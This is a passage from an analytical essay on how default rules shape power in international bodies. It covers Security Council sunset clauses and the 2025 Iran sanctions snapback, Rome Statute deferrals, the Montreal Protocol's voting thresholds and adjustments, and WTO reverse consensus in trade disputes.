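Caron thought the Council could deal with the problem in advance by including an easier way to end a measure in the resolution that created it. The simplest version is a sunset clause. If sanctions expire after a year, renewing them requires nine votes and no veto, so a permanent member that wants them gone can end them by voting against renewal.

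The Council began putting time limits on sanctions in 2000, when frustration over Iraq was high. Its arms embargo on Ethiopia and Eritrea, which were at war with each other, was limited to twelve months and lapsed in May 2001. Time limits then became common in new sanctions, though the Council still imposes some without them.

The wording of a resolution therefore determines what a single permanent member can achieve:

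| Situation | If the Council adopts nothing | What one permanent member can bring about alone |
|---|---|---|
| A proposal for new sanctions | No sanctions | No sanctions |
| Sanctions with no end date | They continue | They continue |
| Sanctions with a sunset clause | They expire | They expire |
| Sanctions lifted subject to snapback, once a state has triggered it | They return | They return |

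A sunset clause shifts the advantage from the permanent member most attached to a measure to the one most opposed, without weakening the veto. In August 2023, thirteen members voted to renew sanctions on people who threatened the peace process in Mali, but Russia vetoed the renewal and the sanctions ended. The investigators of chemical attacks in Syria lost their mandate in the same way in 2017.

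Both defaults have applied to North Korea. The sanctions on its nuclear programme have no end date, so Russia cannot lift them if the United States objects. The panel of experts that reported on violations had a mandate with an end date. Russia vetoed its renewal in March 2024, and the panel closed while the sanctions remained in force.

When peacekeeping missions and sanctions are due to expire under a sunset clause, the Council renews most of the missions and many of the sanctions without a veto. But each renewal lets every permanent member ask for concessions, and a member that cares less than the others about the measure can ask for more.

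### How snapback works

In the negotiations over the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran wanted the UN sanctions lifted. Western governments wanted to be able to restore them if Iran broke the deal, without Russia or China being able to veto their return. Neither an open-ended ban nor a sunset clause could meet both demands.

A partial precedent dates from 1999, when the Council offered to suspend sanctions on Iraq for renewable periods of 120 days. The suspension would end within days of a report that Iraq was not cooperating, unless the Council decided otherwise. Iraq rejected the terms, and the suspension never began.

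The Iran version is in resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously in July 2015, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The earlier sanctions resolutions ended on 16 January 2016, after inspectors had confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed first steps. From then on, restoring them worked as follows:

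1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes to be a significant failure to keep the deal's commitments.
2. This starts a period of 30 days. If no member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within the first ten days, the president of the Council must propose one.
3. The Council votes on that resolution, which needs nine votes and no veto.
4. If the Council has not adopted it by the end of the 30 days, the old sanctions apply again without any further vote.

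The Council votes on whether to continue the sanctions relief, so any permanent member can restore the sanctions by vetoing its continuation. If the Council voted instead on whether to restore sanctions, Russia or China could veto that. As with reverse consensus in trade disputes, the penalty takes effect unless members agree to stop it.

Normally, once sanctions are lifted, one permanent member friendly to the target state can veto their return. Resolution 2231 removed this protection for Iran. Whenever a participant triggered the procedure, sanctions relief needed as much support to continue as it had needed to begin. Once restored, the sanctions would stay in force without a further vote until the Council lifted them in the normal way.

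Any permanent member that was also a participant could therefore restore the sanctions alone, by sending the notification and then vetoing the continuation of relief. In 2015 all five were participants. Russia and China had little reason to use this power, and for as long as the procedure existed they gave up the power to block new sanctions, which Iran would have valued. They probably accepted this because the Western governments would not otherwise have agreed to lift the sanctions. Germany, which has no permanent seat, could start the process but needed other states to complete it.

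Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and the right to restore the old sanctions would have expired with it.

### A dispute over who could trigger it

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. In August 2020 it sent a notification anyway, arguing that resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, including Britain and France, which shared many US complaints about Iran.

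Sievers and Daws explained at the time how the United States could block a resolution denying that it had standing, even if the member proposing it called it procedural. The United States could challenge that label, veto the preliminary question of whether the resolution was procedural, and then veto the resolution itself. This would have been the first double veto in six decades, but it did not happen because the presidents of the Council, first Indonesia and then Niger, declined to act on the notification.

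In September 2020 the United States announced that UN sanctions on Iran were back in force, but almost no other country applied them. The United States withdrew the claim in February 2021. The voting rule would have let it restore the sanctions alone, but the other members did not agree that it was entitled to use the rule. Resolution 2231 did not say who should decide whether it was entitled, so the other members' refusal to accept the claim settled the question in practice.

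### The sanctions return in 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notification on 28 August 2025. All three were still in the deal, so the 2020 objection did not apply to them. They offered to delay the return of sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed negotiations.

On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, which the Republic of Korea had put forward as Council president for that month. Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, reports that Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and the Republic of Korea abstained. The resolution was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even without the Western vetoes.

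Russia told the Council that there were no legal, political or procedural grounds for snapback and that the three European states were themselves "chronic violators" of the resolution. China blamed the American withdrawal in 2018, which had deprived Iran of the economic benefits of the deal and, in its view, left Iran no choice but to comply less. The British representative replied that, to trigger snapback, a participant only had to notify the Council of what it believed was significant non-performance. The French representative added that Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019 and had exceeded every limit in the deal. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records these exchanges.

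The British reading fits the text better, because under the resolution the notifying state's own belief is the trigger and nobody has to confirm it. The Russian argument about the Europeans' conduct is more serious, since it is at least debatable whether a state can use a remedy in an agreement it has itself failed to honour. But the procedure gave Russia no way to get a ruling on that argument. To stop the sanctions from returning, Russia needed nine votes and the consent of the states it was accusing.

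Russia and China tried once more on 26 September, with a resolution to extend the deal's timetable by six months, to 18 April 2026. They pointed to an agreement that Iran had signed with the nuclear inspectors in Cairo on 9 September. France replied that Iran had still not resumed full cooperation or disclosed the location of about 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. The resolution failed with 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions, and every member voted as it had a week earlier. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the Russian representative then insisted that there had been no snapback and would be none.

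The sanctions returned when the 30 days ended on the evening of 27 September, New York time. They froze Iranian assets abroad, banned arms deals and restricted work on ballistic missiles. Russia, China and Iran maintained that resolution 2231 would expire in October as planned and that no UN sanctions would remain.

### What snapback could not restore

The disagreement continued into 2026. In July, Iran's state broadcaster PressTV reported in *Russia, China reject Western push to use UNSC against Iran* (2026) that Russia and China still opposed any Council action on Iran after the resolution expired. Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* that they also opposed reactivating the committee that oversees the sanctions. That dispute came a day after the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate,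 voted in September to refer Iran to the Council.

Snapback had also revived a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions. The UN Secretary-General proposed its members, but they were never approved, and the panel did not start work. On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the extension.

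The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) notes that the sanctions themselves remain in force. The American representative argued that Russia and China wanted to hide their own dealings with Iran, while Russia said the panel had no legal basis because snapback had been illegal. France suggested that Western states might do the monitoring themselves, as a group of countries began to do for North Korea after its panel closed.

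Snapback could restore a legal ban because no new agreement was needed. Enforcing the ban takes new decisions, such as appointing experts and renewing their mandate, and those still need approval under the usual rules. The three European governments could bring back the sanctions over Russian and Chinese objections, but they could not make either country carry them out or allow the UN to monitor its compliance.

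It is also hard to tell what the threat of snapback achieved. It did not stop Iran from exceeding the deal's limits after 2019, although by then the United States had restored its own, more damaging sanctions. The mechanism worked as its drafters intended, because two permanent members opposed the sanctions and could not prevent them. That is little guide to whether the sanctions changed Iran's behaviour.

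### Prosecute unless told to stop

The drafters of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, had to decide what should happen when the Court wanted to prosecute people involved in a conflict that the Security Council was trying to end. They considered both possible defaults for the same power.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, proposed in its 1994 draft that the Court would need the Council's permission to begin a prosecution arising from any situation the Council was dealing with as a threat to peace. The Council would not have had to vote to keep the Court out. Once it had taken up a situation, any permanent member could have protected its own officials, or an ally's, by vetoing permission.

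Many governments objected that this would put the Court under political control. In 1997 Singapore proposed reversing the default, and Article 16 of the final 1998 treaty did so. An investigation or prosecution goes ahead unless the Council passes a resolution asking the Court to defer it for twelve months. The Council can renew the request, but each renewal needs nine votes and no veto.

If fourteen members wanted a prosecution to continue and one permanent member wanted it stopped, the permanent member would prevail under the 1994 draft, but the fourteen would prevail under Article 16. If fourteen wanted it stopped and one permanent member wanted it to continue, that member would prevail under Article 16 because it could veto the deferral. The change therefore shifted power from permanent members who feared the Court to those who supported it. France and the United Kingdom later joined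 the Court, while China, Russia and the United States did not.

The United States wanted to shield peacekeepers from prosecution by the International Criminal Court if their countries had not joined it. It could not achieve this with a veto under Article 16, but it could veto the renewal of peacekeeping missions, which expire unless the Council extends them. On 30 June 2002 it vetoed an extension of the UN mission in Bosnia and made clear that it might block other missions too. Twelve days later the Council unanimously asked the Court not to pursue such peacekeepers for a year.

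The Council renewed the request in June 2003, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining. In 2004, after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the United States could not find nine votes and withdrew its proposal to renew it for another year, so the protection lapsed without a vote.

African governments met the same obstacle in November 2013, when they asked the Council to defer the Court's cases against Kenya's president and deputy president. Seven members voted for a deferral, eight abstained and none voted against. The proposal fell two votes short, and the cases continued.

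## The Montreal Protocol: cuts that went ahead unless two-thirds stopped them

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Under its original text, countries had to halve their use of the main group of these chemicals by 1998 unless a large majority of members voted to cancel the cut. The members never used this rule, because in 1990 they replaced the cut with an earlier and deeper one.

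### What the treaty controls

The main chemicals the treaty covered were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989. From July 1989, each industrial country had to keep its consumption of CFCs at or below its 1986 level. The limit would fall to 80 percent of that level in July 1993 and to 50 percent in July 1998. The treaty required only a freeze for halons, a group of firefighting chemicals. Developing countries that consumed little could delay each step by ten years.

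Consumption here means production plus imports minus exports. The treaty also lets any member, or "party", set stricter limits at home than it requires, without a vote by the other parties.

### Two majorities in the 1987 text

Article 2 contained two voting rules that are easy to confuse. One, in paragraph 4, covered cancelling the cut to 50 percent. In the official text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1990), the cut applied unless two-thirds of the parties present and voting decided otherwise, and those parties had to represent at least two-thirds of the total consumption of all parties. The earlier cut, to 80 percent, had no such clause.

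Paragraph 9 covered other changes to the controls, known as adjustments. If the parties tried and failed to reach consensus, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of those present and voting, and its supporters had to represent at least half of total consumption. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) prints this wording beside the version that replaced it.

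The "double two-thirds" majority was therefore needed to cancel a cut, although people sometimes say it was needed to impose one. The rule is also easy to mistake for current law, because one composite text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) still includes the clause next to the controls that replaced it.

The consumption figures show whom each rule empowered. According to the *Report of the Secretariat on the Reporting of Data by the Parties* (1991) from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the United States accounted for 30.3 percent of the parties' 1986 consumption, the European Economic Community (EEC) for 29.2, Japan for 12.1 and the Soviet Union for 11.6. These are shares of raw tonnage. The treaty weights each chemical by how much ozone it destroys, so the official shares would have been slightly different.

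No party had more than a third of consumption, so none could keep the scheduled cut in place alone. The United States could do it with Japan, for a combined 42 percent, or with just Canada and Australia, for 33.5 percent, slightly over a third. Blocking an adjustment took more than half of consumption, and the United States and the EEC were the only pair with that much.

| Decision | Votes needed | Large consumers that could stop it |
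|---|---|---|
| Cancel the cut to 50 percent (1987 rule) | Two-thirds of parties voting, with two-thirds of consumption | The United States or the EEC, together with Japan or the Soviet Union; the United States and the EEC together |
| Adjust a control (1987 rule) | Two-thirds of parties voting, with half of consumption | The United States and the EEC together; either one with both Japan and the Soviet Union |
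| Adjust a control (1990 rule) | Two-thirds of parties voting, with a majority of developing parties and a majority of the others | None through consumption; half of either group can stop it |

Smaller states could also block either decision if enough of them voted together. The treaty had 56 member states in May 1990. If all of them voted, a two-thirds majority was 38, so any 19 could keep the cut in place or block an adjustment.

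The headcount included only the parties that voted, but the consumption count included all parties. The United States and Japan could therefore have kept the cut in place by not attending the vote.

The text did not specify which year's consumption to count. If the parties had used current figures, countries that gave up CFCs quickly would have lost voting weight to slower ones. According to UNEP's data, CFC consumption fell by about a quarter between 1986 and 1989 in both the United States and the EEC. By the late 1990s, the countries that still depended on CFCs, and had the most reason to cancel the cut, might have held much of the weight.

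### The bargain over an automatic cut

In April 1987 the chairman of the negotiations drew up a text with two options for the second cut. It would take effect either six years after the treaty did, if a majority of parties approved, or automatically after eight years, unless two-thirds of the parties reversed it.

According to the US Department of State's *Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations*, written that May, the European Community and Japan preferred a vote to approve the cut, while Canada, Sweden, Norway, Finland, Austria, Switzerland and New Zealand preferred the automatic version. The paper describes the Soviet Union as leaning towards it too, but the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) lists the Soviet Union among the opponents of any second cut.

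American officials had the same argument among themselves. The Interior Department and the White House science office wanted even the first cut to depend on a vote after a scientific review in 1990. Lee Thomas, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), wanted firm dates that only new information could change. The chief American negotiator, Benedick (1987), wrote in *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* that Thomas thought a schedule companies could rely on would give them a strong incentive to develop substitutes. If a cut still needed a vote, companies would not know whether anyone would buy the substitutes.

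President Reagan's economic advisers helped settle the matter by estimating that a freeze and the first cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, mostly from skin cancer, and that the second cut would prevent another 78,700. They put the benefits of the freeze and first cut at about 100 times the costs. The National Security Archive reports that Reagan then approved every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. He instructed the negotiators to seek both cuts, each to take effect automatically unless a two-thirds vote reversed it.

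The consumption test had a different origin, in American officials' worry that many small countries could outvote the United States and the European Community. The treaty's parent agreement, the 1985 Vienna Convention, gives each state one vote, and Benedick's papers mention the possibility that developing countries would control the voting. Since the Convention ruled out giving large states extra votes, the State Department proposed a second requirement, such as that the majority of parties also account for half or two-thirds of production and imports.

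American officials wanted this test mainly to guard against unwelcome new controls, but it also made existing ones harder to cancel. UNEP's seventh draft of the treaty let two-thirds of the parties cancel the second cut if they accounted for at least half of global consumption. The final text raised the required share of consumption to two-thirds. Under the draft, the United States and the EEC could have blocked cancellation through their share of consumption only by acting together, or if one of them won over both Japan and the Soviet Union. The final text let either do so with one large partner.

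Large consumers had similar power over whether the treaty took effect. At least eleven states, together accounting for at least two-thirds of global consumption, had to ratify it first. The US Department of State put the American share at about 30 percent, so refusals by the United States and a few other states would have been enough to block it.

### What developing countries gained in 1990

When the parties met in London in June 1990, the treaty had so far failed to halt the loss of ozone, as Gallagher wrote in a law journal. Scientists had also identified more chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Deeper cuts would achieve little if developing countries stayed outside the treaty and built their own CFC industries. China and India had made clear that they would not join without help to obtain new technology.

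The consumption test gave developing countries little reason to feel that the treaty was theirs. According to UNEP's *Revised Report on Data on Production, Imports, Exports and Consumption* (1990), those that had joined accounted for only 4.8 percent of the parties' 1986 consumption. Those that had not joined consumed nearly twice as much, but even together the two groups consumed far too little to block an adjustment under that test.

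In London, governments agreed to replace the consumption test with two group majorities. An adjustment still needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, but these must now include a majority of the developing parties and a majority of the others. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* also set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of meeting the controls. The amendment states that their ability to comply depends on this money and on access to technology. A country that cannot comply because the help is inadequate can notify the other parties, who may not start proceedings against it until they have met to consider the problem.

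UNEP's 1991 report lists 38 developing and 32 developed countries among the treaty's member states. Suppose all 70 voted, each in the group the report lists it under. An adjustment would need 47 votes, including at least 20 from developing countries and 17 from developed countries. Nineteen developing countries could block it, whereas the old headcount would have required 24.

The United States lost far more than the developing countries gained. Under the 1987 rule, the United States and the EEC could together block an adjustment. Under the 1990 rule, the American share of CFC consumption no longer affected the vote, and the United States and the EEC's twelve members had only 13 of the 16 votes needed to block an adjustment in the developed group.

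Growth in the treaty's membership has since reversed the effect of the two group majorities. All 197 states that can join have done so, and nearly 150 of them count as developing. If everyone votes, any 66 states can block an adjustment by denying it the overall two-thirds majority. That is fewer than half of the developing group, so the requirement for separate majorities, which developing countries won in 1990, gives them no extra protection. It now mainly protects richer countries from the danger that American officials described in 1987, because about 25 of them can stop a change that every other state supports.

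### Adjustments and amendments

An adjustment changes the limits or dates for chemicals that the treaty already controls. It needs no ratification and binds every party, including any that voted against it, normally six months after the UN sends out formal notice. An amendment can change anything in the treaty, including the list of chemicals, but it binds only the parties that ratify it.

Adopting an amendment takes fewer votes than adopting an adjustment, which binds states without their individual consent. If consensus fails, an amendment needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, with no separate majorities for the two groups.

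Adjustments took effect much faster than amendments. The parties adopted their first adjustments on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment adopted at the same meeting took effect in August 1992, and only for countries that had ratified it. In November 1992, the parties adopted further adjustments and another amendment in Copenhagen. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the adjustments would bind all parties from 22 September 1993. By the end of July 1993, only four parties had ratified the amendment, which needed twenty ratifications to take effect.

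UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings. Several concern hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses but still do some damage to ozone, and methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill pests in soil.

| Meeting | Main changes |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs and halons to end by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Halons to end in 1994, CFCs and several other chemicals in 1996, with exemptions for essential uses |
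| Vienna, 1995 | Lower cap on HCFCs; methyl bromide to end in 2010; developing countries to end HCFCs in 2040 |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide to end in 2005, and in 2015 in developing countries |
| Beijing, 1999 | New limits on what industrial countries may produce to supply developing ones, falling to zero in 2010 for CFCs and halons |
| Montreal, 2007 | Main HCFC phase-out ten years earlier |
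| Quito, 2018 | More permitted uses for the small remaining allowance of HCFCs |

The end dates in each row are for industrial countries unless the row names developing countries. The details for 1995 to 1999 are in UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* and the later texts printed with it.

The parties appear to have adopted every adjustment by consensus, as the treaty asks them to try to do. The voting rule may still have influenced the talks, because a party that held out alone knew that the others could outvote it and that the result would bind it. But there is no recorded vote to show how the thresholds would have worked in a real dispute.

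### Whether an adjustment can loosen a control

Article 2(9) lets the parties decide on "further adjustments and reductions" and on their scope, amount and timing. The more natural reading is that adjustments can loosen limits or tighten them, since the text would otherwise need to mention only reductions. The word "further" could also be read as permitting only stricter limits.

The parties have loosened controls in this way, though only slightly. The London adjustments removed the 1993 cut to 80 percent but moved the cut to 50 percent forward from 1998 to 1995. The new schedule was stricter overall, but it would have allowed countries to consume more CFCs from July 1993 to the end of 1994. The Copenhagen adjustments then imposed a 75 percent cut from January 1994, so the looser limit lasted only six months.

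HCFCs provide a clearer case of the parties using an adjustment to relax a restriction that an earlier adjustment had imposed. In 1995 the parties decided that industrial countries could use their last small allowance of HCFCs only to service existing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment. In 2018 they added other uses, including servicing fire-protection equipment and making rocket engines, but kept the total allowance the same.

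Since March 1991, the general voting rule has required the same majorities to delay a phase-out as to bring it forward. The double two-thirds rule was in force for just over two years and ended long before the cut it protected was due. The parties adopted all later tightening under a rule that would have let the same majority reverse it.

### Exemptions

The more important way to loosen a control is to exempt particular uses. Under the 1992 adjustments, the ban on CFCs exempts uses that the parties agree are essential. They decided that, to qualify, a use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical to the functioning of society, and must have no feasible alternative. The best-known example was asthma inhalers, which used CFCs as a propellant. The parties later created a similar exemption for critical uses of methyl bromide.

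The ban applies in full unless the parties decide to grant an exemption. But the voting requirement is less strict for an exemption than for an adjustment. The treaty sets no special majority for exemptions, so the general rules of procedure apply. These require two-thirds of the parties present and voting, without separate group majorities. The parties could therefore exempt a large user from part of the ban without the majority in each group that they would need to postpone the whole ban by a year.

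A dispute over methyl bromide tested this arrangement. The United States wanted large exemptions for 2005, the first year of the ban in industrial countries, because its strawberry and tomato growers said they had no good replacement. The parties could not agree at their regular meeting in 2003 and had to hold a special one in March 2004. There they approved American use equal to about 35 percent of the 1991 level, with new production and imports supplying up to 30 percent of that level. The default put pressure on the United States to compromise, but the country still obtained a large exception to a ban it had accepted.

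The decision then led to a lawsuit over its force in American law. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, argued that the EPA had allowed too much new production because it had not properly accounted for existing stocks, as the parties' decision required. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court ruled against the group, holding that the parties' decisions on critical uses were political commitments between governments and not law that American courts could enforce. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, an international meeting could change American law without Congress, which would raise serious constitutional problems.

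The case was about an exemption, so the court did not have to decide whether adjustments have more legal force. There is a stronger argument for enforcing adjustments, because the treaty states that they bind all parties. Even so, the ruling shows that when an international body's votes are meant to take effect inside its member states, they can bind the governments while national courts decline to enforce them.

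### Why the Kigali change needed an amendment

In 2016 governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. They were not on the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals, so the parties could not use an adjustment to limit them.

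A sentence in the 1987 text made a decision to add or remove a chemical effective once two-thirds of the parties voting had accepted it. The same article also referred to the ordinary procedure for amendments, and it was unclear how the two fitted together. The London Amendment deleted the sentence. States have since accepted that a vote can bind them to faster action on chemicals they have agreed to control, but not to action on new ones.

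Before the meeting, UNEP prepared a document combining four competing proposals for an amendment to control HFCs. By then the European Union had dropped its idea of keeping HFCs in a separate category from the treaty's other controlled substances. Once HFCs were on the list, the parties could change the HFC schedule by adjustment, as they had done for CFCs.

The Kigali Amendment took effect on 1 January 2019 for the countries that had ratified it. The United States ratified it in October 2022, six years after helping to negotiate it. An adjustment would have bound the United States without a Senate vote.

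### How much the voting rules explain

Under the Protocol, countries have almost entirely stopped making CFCs for uses that release them into the air, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover within decades. The rule that made cuts automatic and hard to cancel may have contributed to this success.

Thomas's argument is the best reason to do so. If companies in 1987 believed the cut would happen, they had a reason to invest in substitutes before any vote could take place. American and European CFC consumption had fallen by about a quarter by 1989, which fits this account, since the treaty did not require any reduction until 1993.

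But the same fall has other explanations. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was declining over populated areas as well as Antarctica, and within weeks DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. European consumers were also turning against spray cans that contained CFCs. The effect of an automatic cut would be hard to separate from the effect of these pressures, and the treaty would have sent a similar signal even if cancelling the cut had taken only a simple majority.

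Industry had also begun to change its position before negotiators wrote the rule. In September 1986 an alliance of American producers and users dropped its complete opposition to controls. According to Benedick's papers, a court settlement required the EPA to decide whether to regulate CFCs further, and a treaty appealed to American companies because its limits would also apply to their foreign competitors.

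The industry was unusually concentrated, which made agreement easier. According to the Ozone Secretariat's figures, 13 parties, counting the EEC as one, accounted for 99.5 percent of the production that countries reported for 1986. A few governments and companies could therefore make most of the cuts.

For everyone else, trade and money probably mattered more than votes. The parties had to ban CFC imports from countries outside the treaty from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. A country that imported its CFCs would lose most of its suppliers if it stayed out, while a developing country that joined could have the Multilateral Fund pay for its new equipment. Membership rose from 56 to 70 states in the year after the London meeting, and China and India soon joined too.

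The power to bind every party by adjustment deserves more credit than the double two-thirds rule. It let governments move the CFC phase-out in industrial countries from 2000 to 1996 without waiting for dozens of parliaments to ratify the change. But governments used this power because they already agreed, and they agreed largely because substitutes had turned out cheaper and better than most people expected in 1987.

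The parties made decisions about methyl bromide under the same voting rules as CFCs, but growers had no equally good replacement, and the United States sought exemptions on a scale that nobody had needed for CFCs. American growers gave up most of their methyl bromide over the following decade as alternatives improved, and the last American critical-use exemptions were for 2016. The long dispute over the ban on commercial whaling also shows that a high threshold for lifting a restriction does not guarantee that members will accept it.

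## The World Trade Organization: consensus to act and consensus to stop

Like the Montreal Protocol's parties, the 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main global trade agreements, usually decide by consensus. They too could outvote one another on most subjects but almost never do. In practice, one member's objection can block a new decision or keep an old one in place. The main exception is dispute settlement, where since 1995 most steps have gone ahead unless every member agrees to stop them.

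### The votes that members could take

Articles IX and X of the Marrakesh Agreement, the 1994 treaty that founded the WTO, set out the voting rules. Members first seek consensus, and if they don't reach it, they can usually vote. Each member has one vote, but the EU and its 27 member states, all of which are WTO members, have 27 votes in total.

| Decision | Majority needed if consensus fails |
|---|---|
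| Ordinary decisions | More than half of the votes cast |
| Interpreting the trade agreements | Three-quarters of all members |
| Waiving a member's obligation | Three-quarters of all members |
| Admitting a new member | Two-thirds of all members |
| Sending an amendment to members for acceptance | Two-thirds of all members |
| Adding an agreement among only some members to the WTO's rules | No vote possible |

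A waiver would take about 125 votes, so about 42 members could block one.

These thresholds depend on the type of decision, not its direction, though waivers may be an exception. Every waiver must have an end date, and members review those lasting more than a year annually. They can end a waiver early at a review, and the treaty sets no special majority for doing so. Read literally, the treaty requires three-quarters of all members to release a member from a rule, but only more than half of the votes cast to hold it to the rule again. Nobody seems to have tested this reading.

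*Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (Naidu, 2026) describes the two stages of an amendment. Members first spend at least 90 days seeking consensus on whether to send the text to governments. If they don't reach it, two-thirds of them can send it. Most amendments that change members' rights then take effect once two-thirds of members have accepted them, but only for those members. Three-quarters of members can decide that a member which refuses must leave or ask permission to stay. An amendment to Article IX or Article X, however, takes effect only when every member has accepted it.

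### Why members do not vote

Votes at the WTO have been so rare that writers keep citing the same one. *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025) gives the example of Ecuador's admission, decided on 16 August 1995, in the organization's first year. Members also voted on some waivers around that time.

Those ballots seem to have continued a practice from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, whose members often voted formally on terms they had already agreed. They are therefore poor evidence that a majority was willing to override a minority. In November 1995 the General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, decided to seek consensus on waivers and admissions too, and to vote only if that failed.

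Members give good reasons for avoiding votes, namely that a government is more likely to obey a decision it could have stopped, and that a state that loses a vote on something vital may ignore the result. They also avoid votes out of self-interest. The largest economies can rely on their share of the votes at the IMF, but at the WTO the United States has the same single vote as the smallest island state, so consensus is its only protection against being outvoted. Small states have no extra votes either. Almost every government can imagine being in the minority on some issue, and a successful vote against another member would set a precedent for outvoting that government too.

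In May 2024, 46 members spoke in a General Council debate about whether some states were abusing consensus. The African Group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) Group argued that consensus protects the smallest and poorest members from the power of the large ones. Nine members, including Singapore, Switzerland and The Gambia, asked everyone to practise "responsible consensus", which meant weighing the interests of the whole system and being ready to compromise. Türkiye objected that it was unclear how this would work. The ACP Group suspected the proposal was a first step towards removing the veto.

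Some evidence supports the protective view. In 2003 many African and other poor countries refused to open the negotiations that richer members wanted on investment, competition policy and government purchasing. The members dropped all three subjects from the current round of talks in 2004.

However, the right to block a decision alone has mostly served large states, which can better withstand the consequences of using it. A small country that depends on a larger one for aid or export markets risks a great deal by standing alone against it, and a country with no delegation in Geneva may not be present to object. The United States and India have held out longest against nearly all the other members. Consensus does help small states when they act as a group.

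The poorer members are also less united than the two groups' statements suggest. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out that the ACP Group has said nothing positive about agreements among only some members, although two-thirds of its members have joined one, on investment.

### How the 1995 rules reversed the default in disputes

Under GATT, a state with a complaint about another's trade barriers could ask for a panel, a small group of experts who would rule on it. GATT's members had to agree by consensus to set up the panel, adopt its report and authorize retaliation. The accused state took part in these decisions, so it could block any of them. In 1989, the members gave complainants something close to a right to a panel, but the losing party could still block the report, which had no legal force until the members adopted it.

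Losing parties used this power less often than one might expect, partly because each government hoped to win cases of its own. GATT's members adopted roughly 100 reports in 47 years and left at least 20 unadopted, most of them after 1980. The exact counts depend on how one treats early working parties and cases that ended in a settlement. The members authorized retaliation only once, by the Netherlands against the United States in 1952, and the Dutch never carried it out.

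The Dispute Settlement Understanding, which took effect with the WTO in 1995, reversed the default at four points:

1. The members set up a panel, at the latest at the second meeting where the complainant asks for one, unless there is a consensus against it.
2. They adopt the panel's report within 60 days, unless a party appeals or there is a consensus against adoption.
3. If a party appeals, they adopt the ruling of the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal, within 30 days, unless there is a consensus against it.
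4. If the losing state does not comply, they authorize the winner to retaliate, unless there is a consensus against it.

Under reverse consensus, a WTO dispute report is adopted unless there is a consensus against it. That consensus would have to include the state that had just won, so rejection is almost impossible. The Security Council's later snapback on Iran relied on a similar default.

Under GATT, all n members had to agree to adopt a report, so one member could block it. Since 1995, a report has been adopted unless all n members agree to refuse it, so one member in favor is enough. Under both rules, the thresholds for adopting and refusing add up to n + 1, so one side always meets its threshold. Under ordinary consensus, starting and stopping a measure each take all n members. These thresholds add up to 2n, the highest possible total, and any disagreement keeps things as they are.

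### Bananas under both rules

The European Community's rules on bananas gave better terms to growers in former European colonies than to those in Latin America. Colombia, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Nicaragua and Venezuela complained under GATT. Panels ruled in their favor in 1993, on the separate import rules of several European states, and in 1994, on the common rules that replaced them. The Community blocked adoption of both reports. Four of the five countries then accepted guaranteed shares of the European market in return for dropping the case.

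In 1996 Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico and the United States complained to the WTO about the European Community's common rules on banana imports. A panel and then the Appellate Body ruled against the Community, and this time it could not block the result. The members adopted the reports on 25 September 1997.

The Community changed its rules, but a further ruling found that the changes were not enough. In April 1999 the members authorized the United States to raise duties on $191.4 million of European goods a year, and in May 2000 they authorized retaliation by Ecuador worth $201.6 million a year. The Community settled with both countries in 2001. It did not reach a wider deal with the Latin American exporters until 2009, and the parties formally closed the case in 2012.

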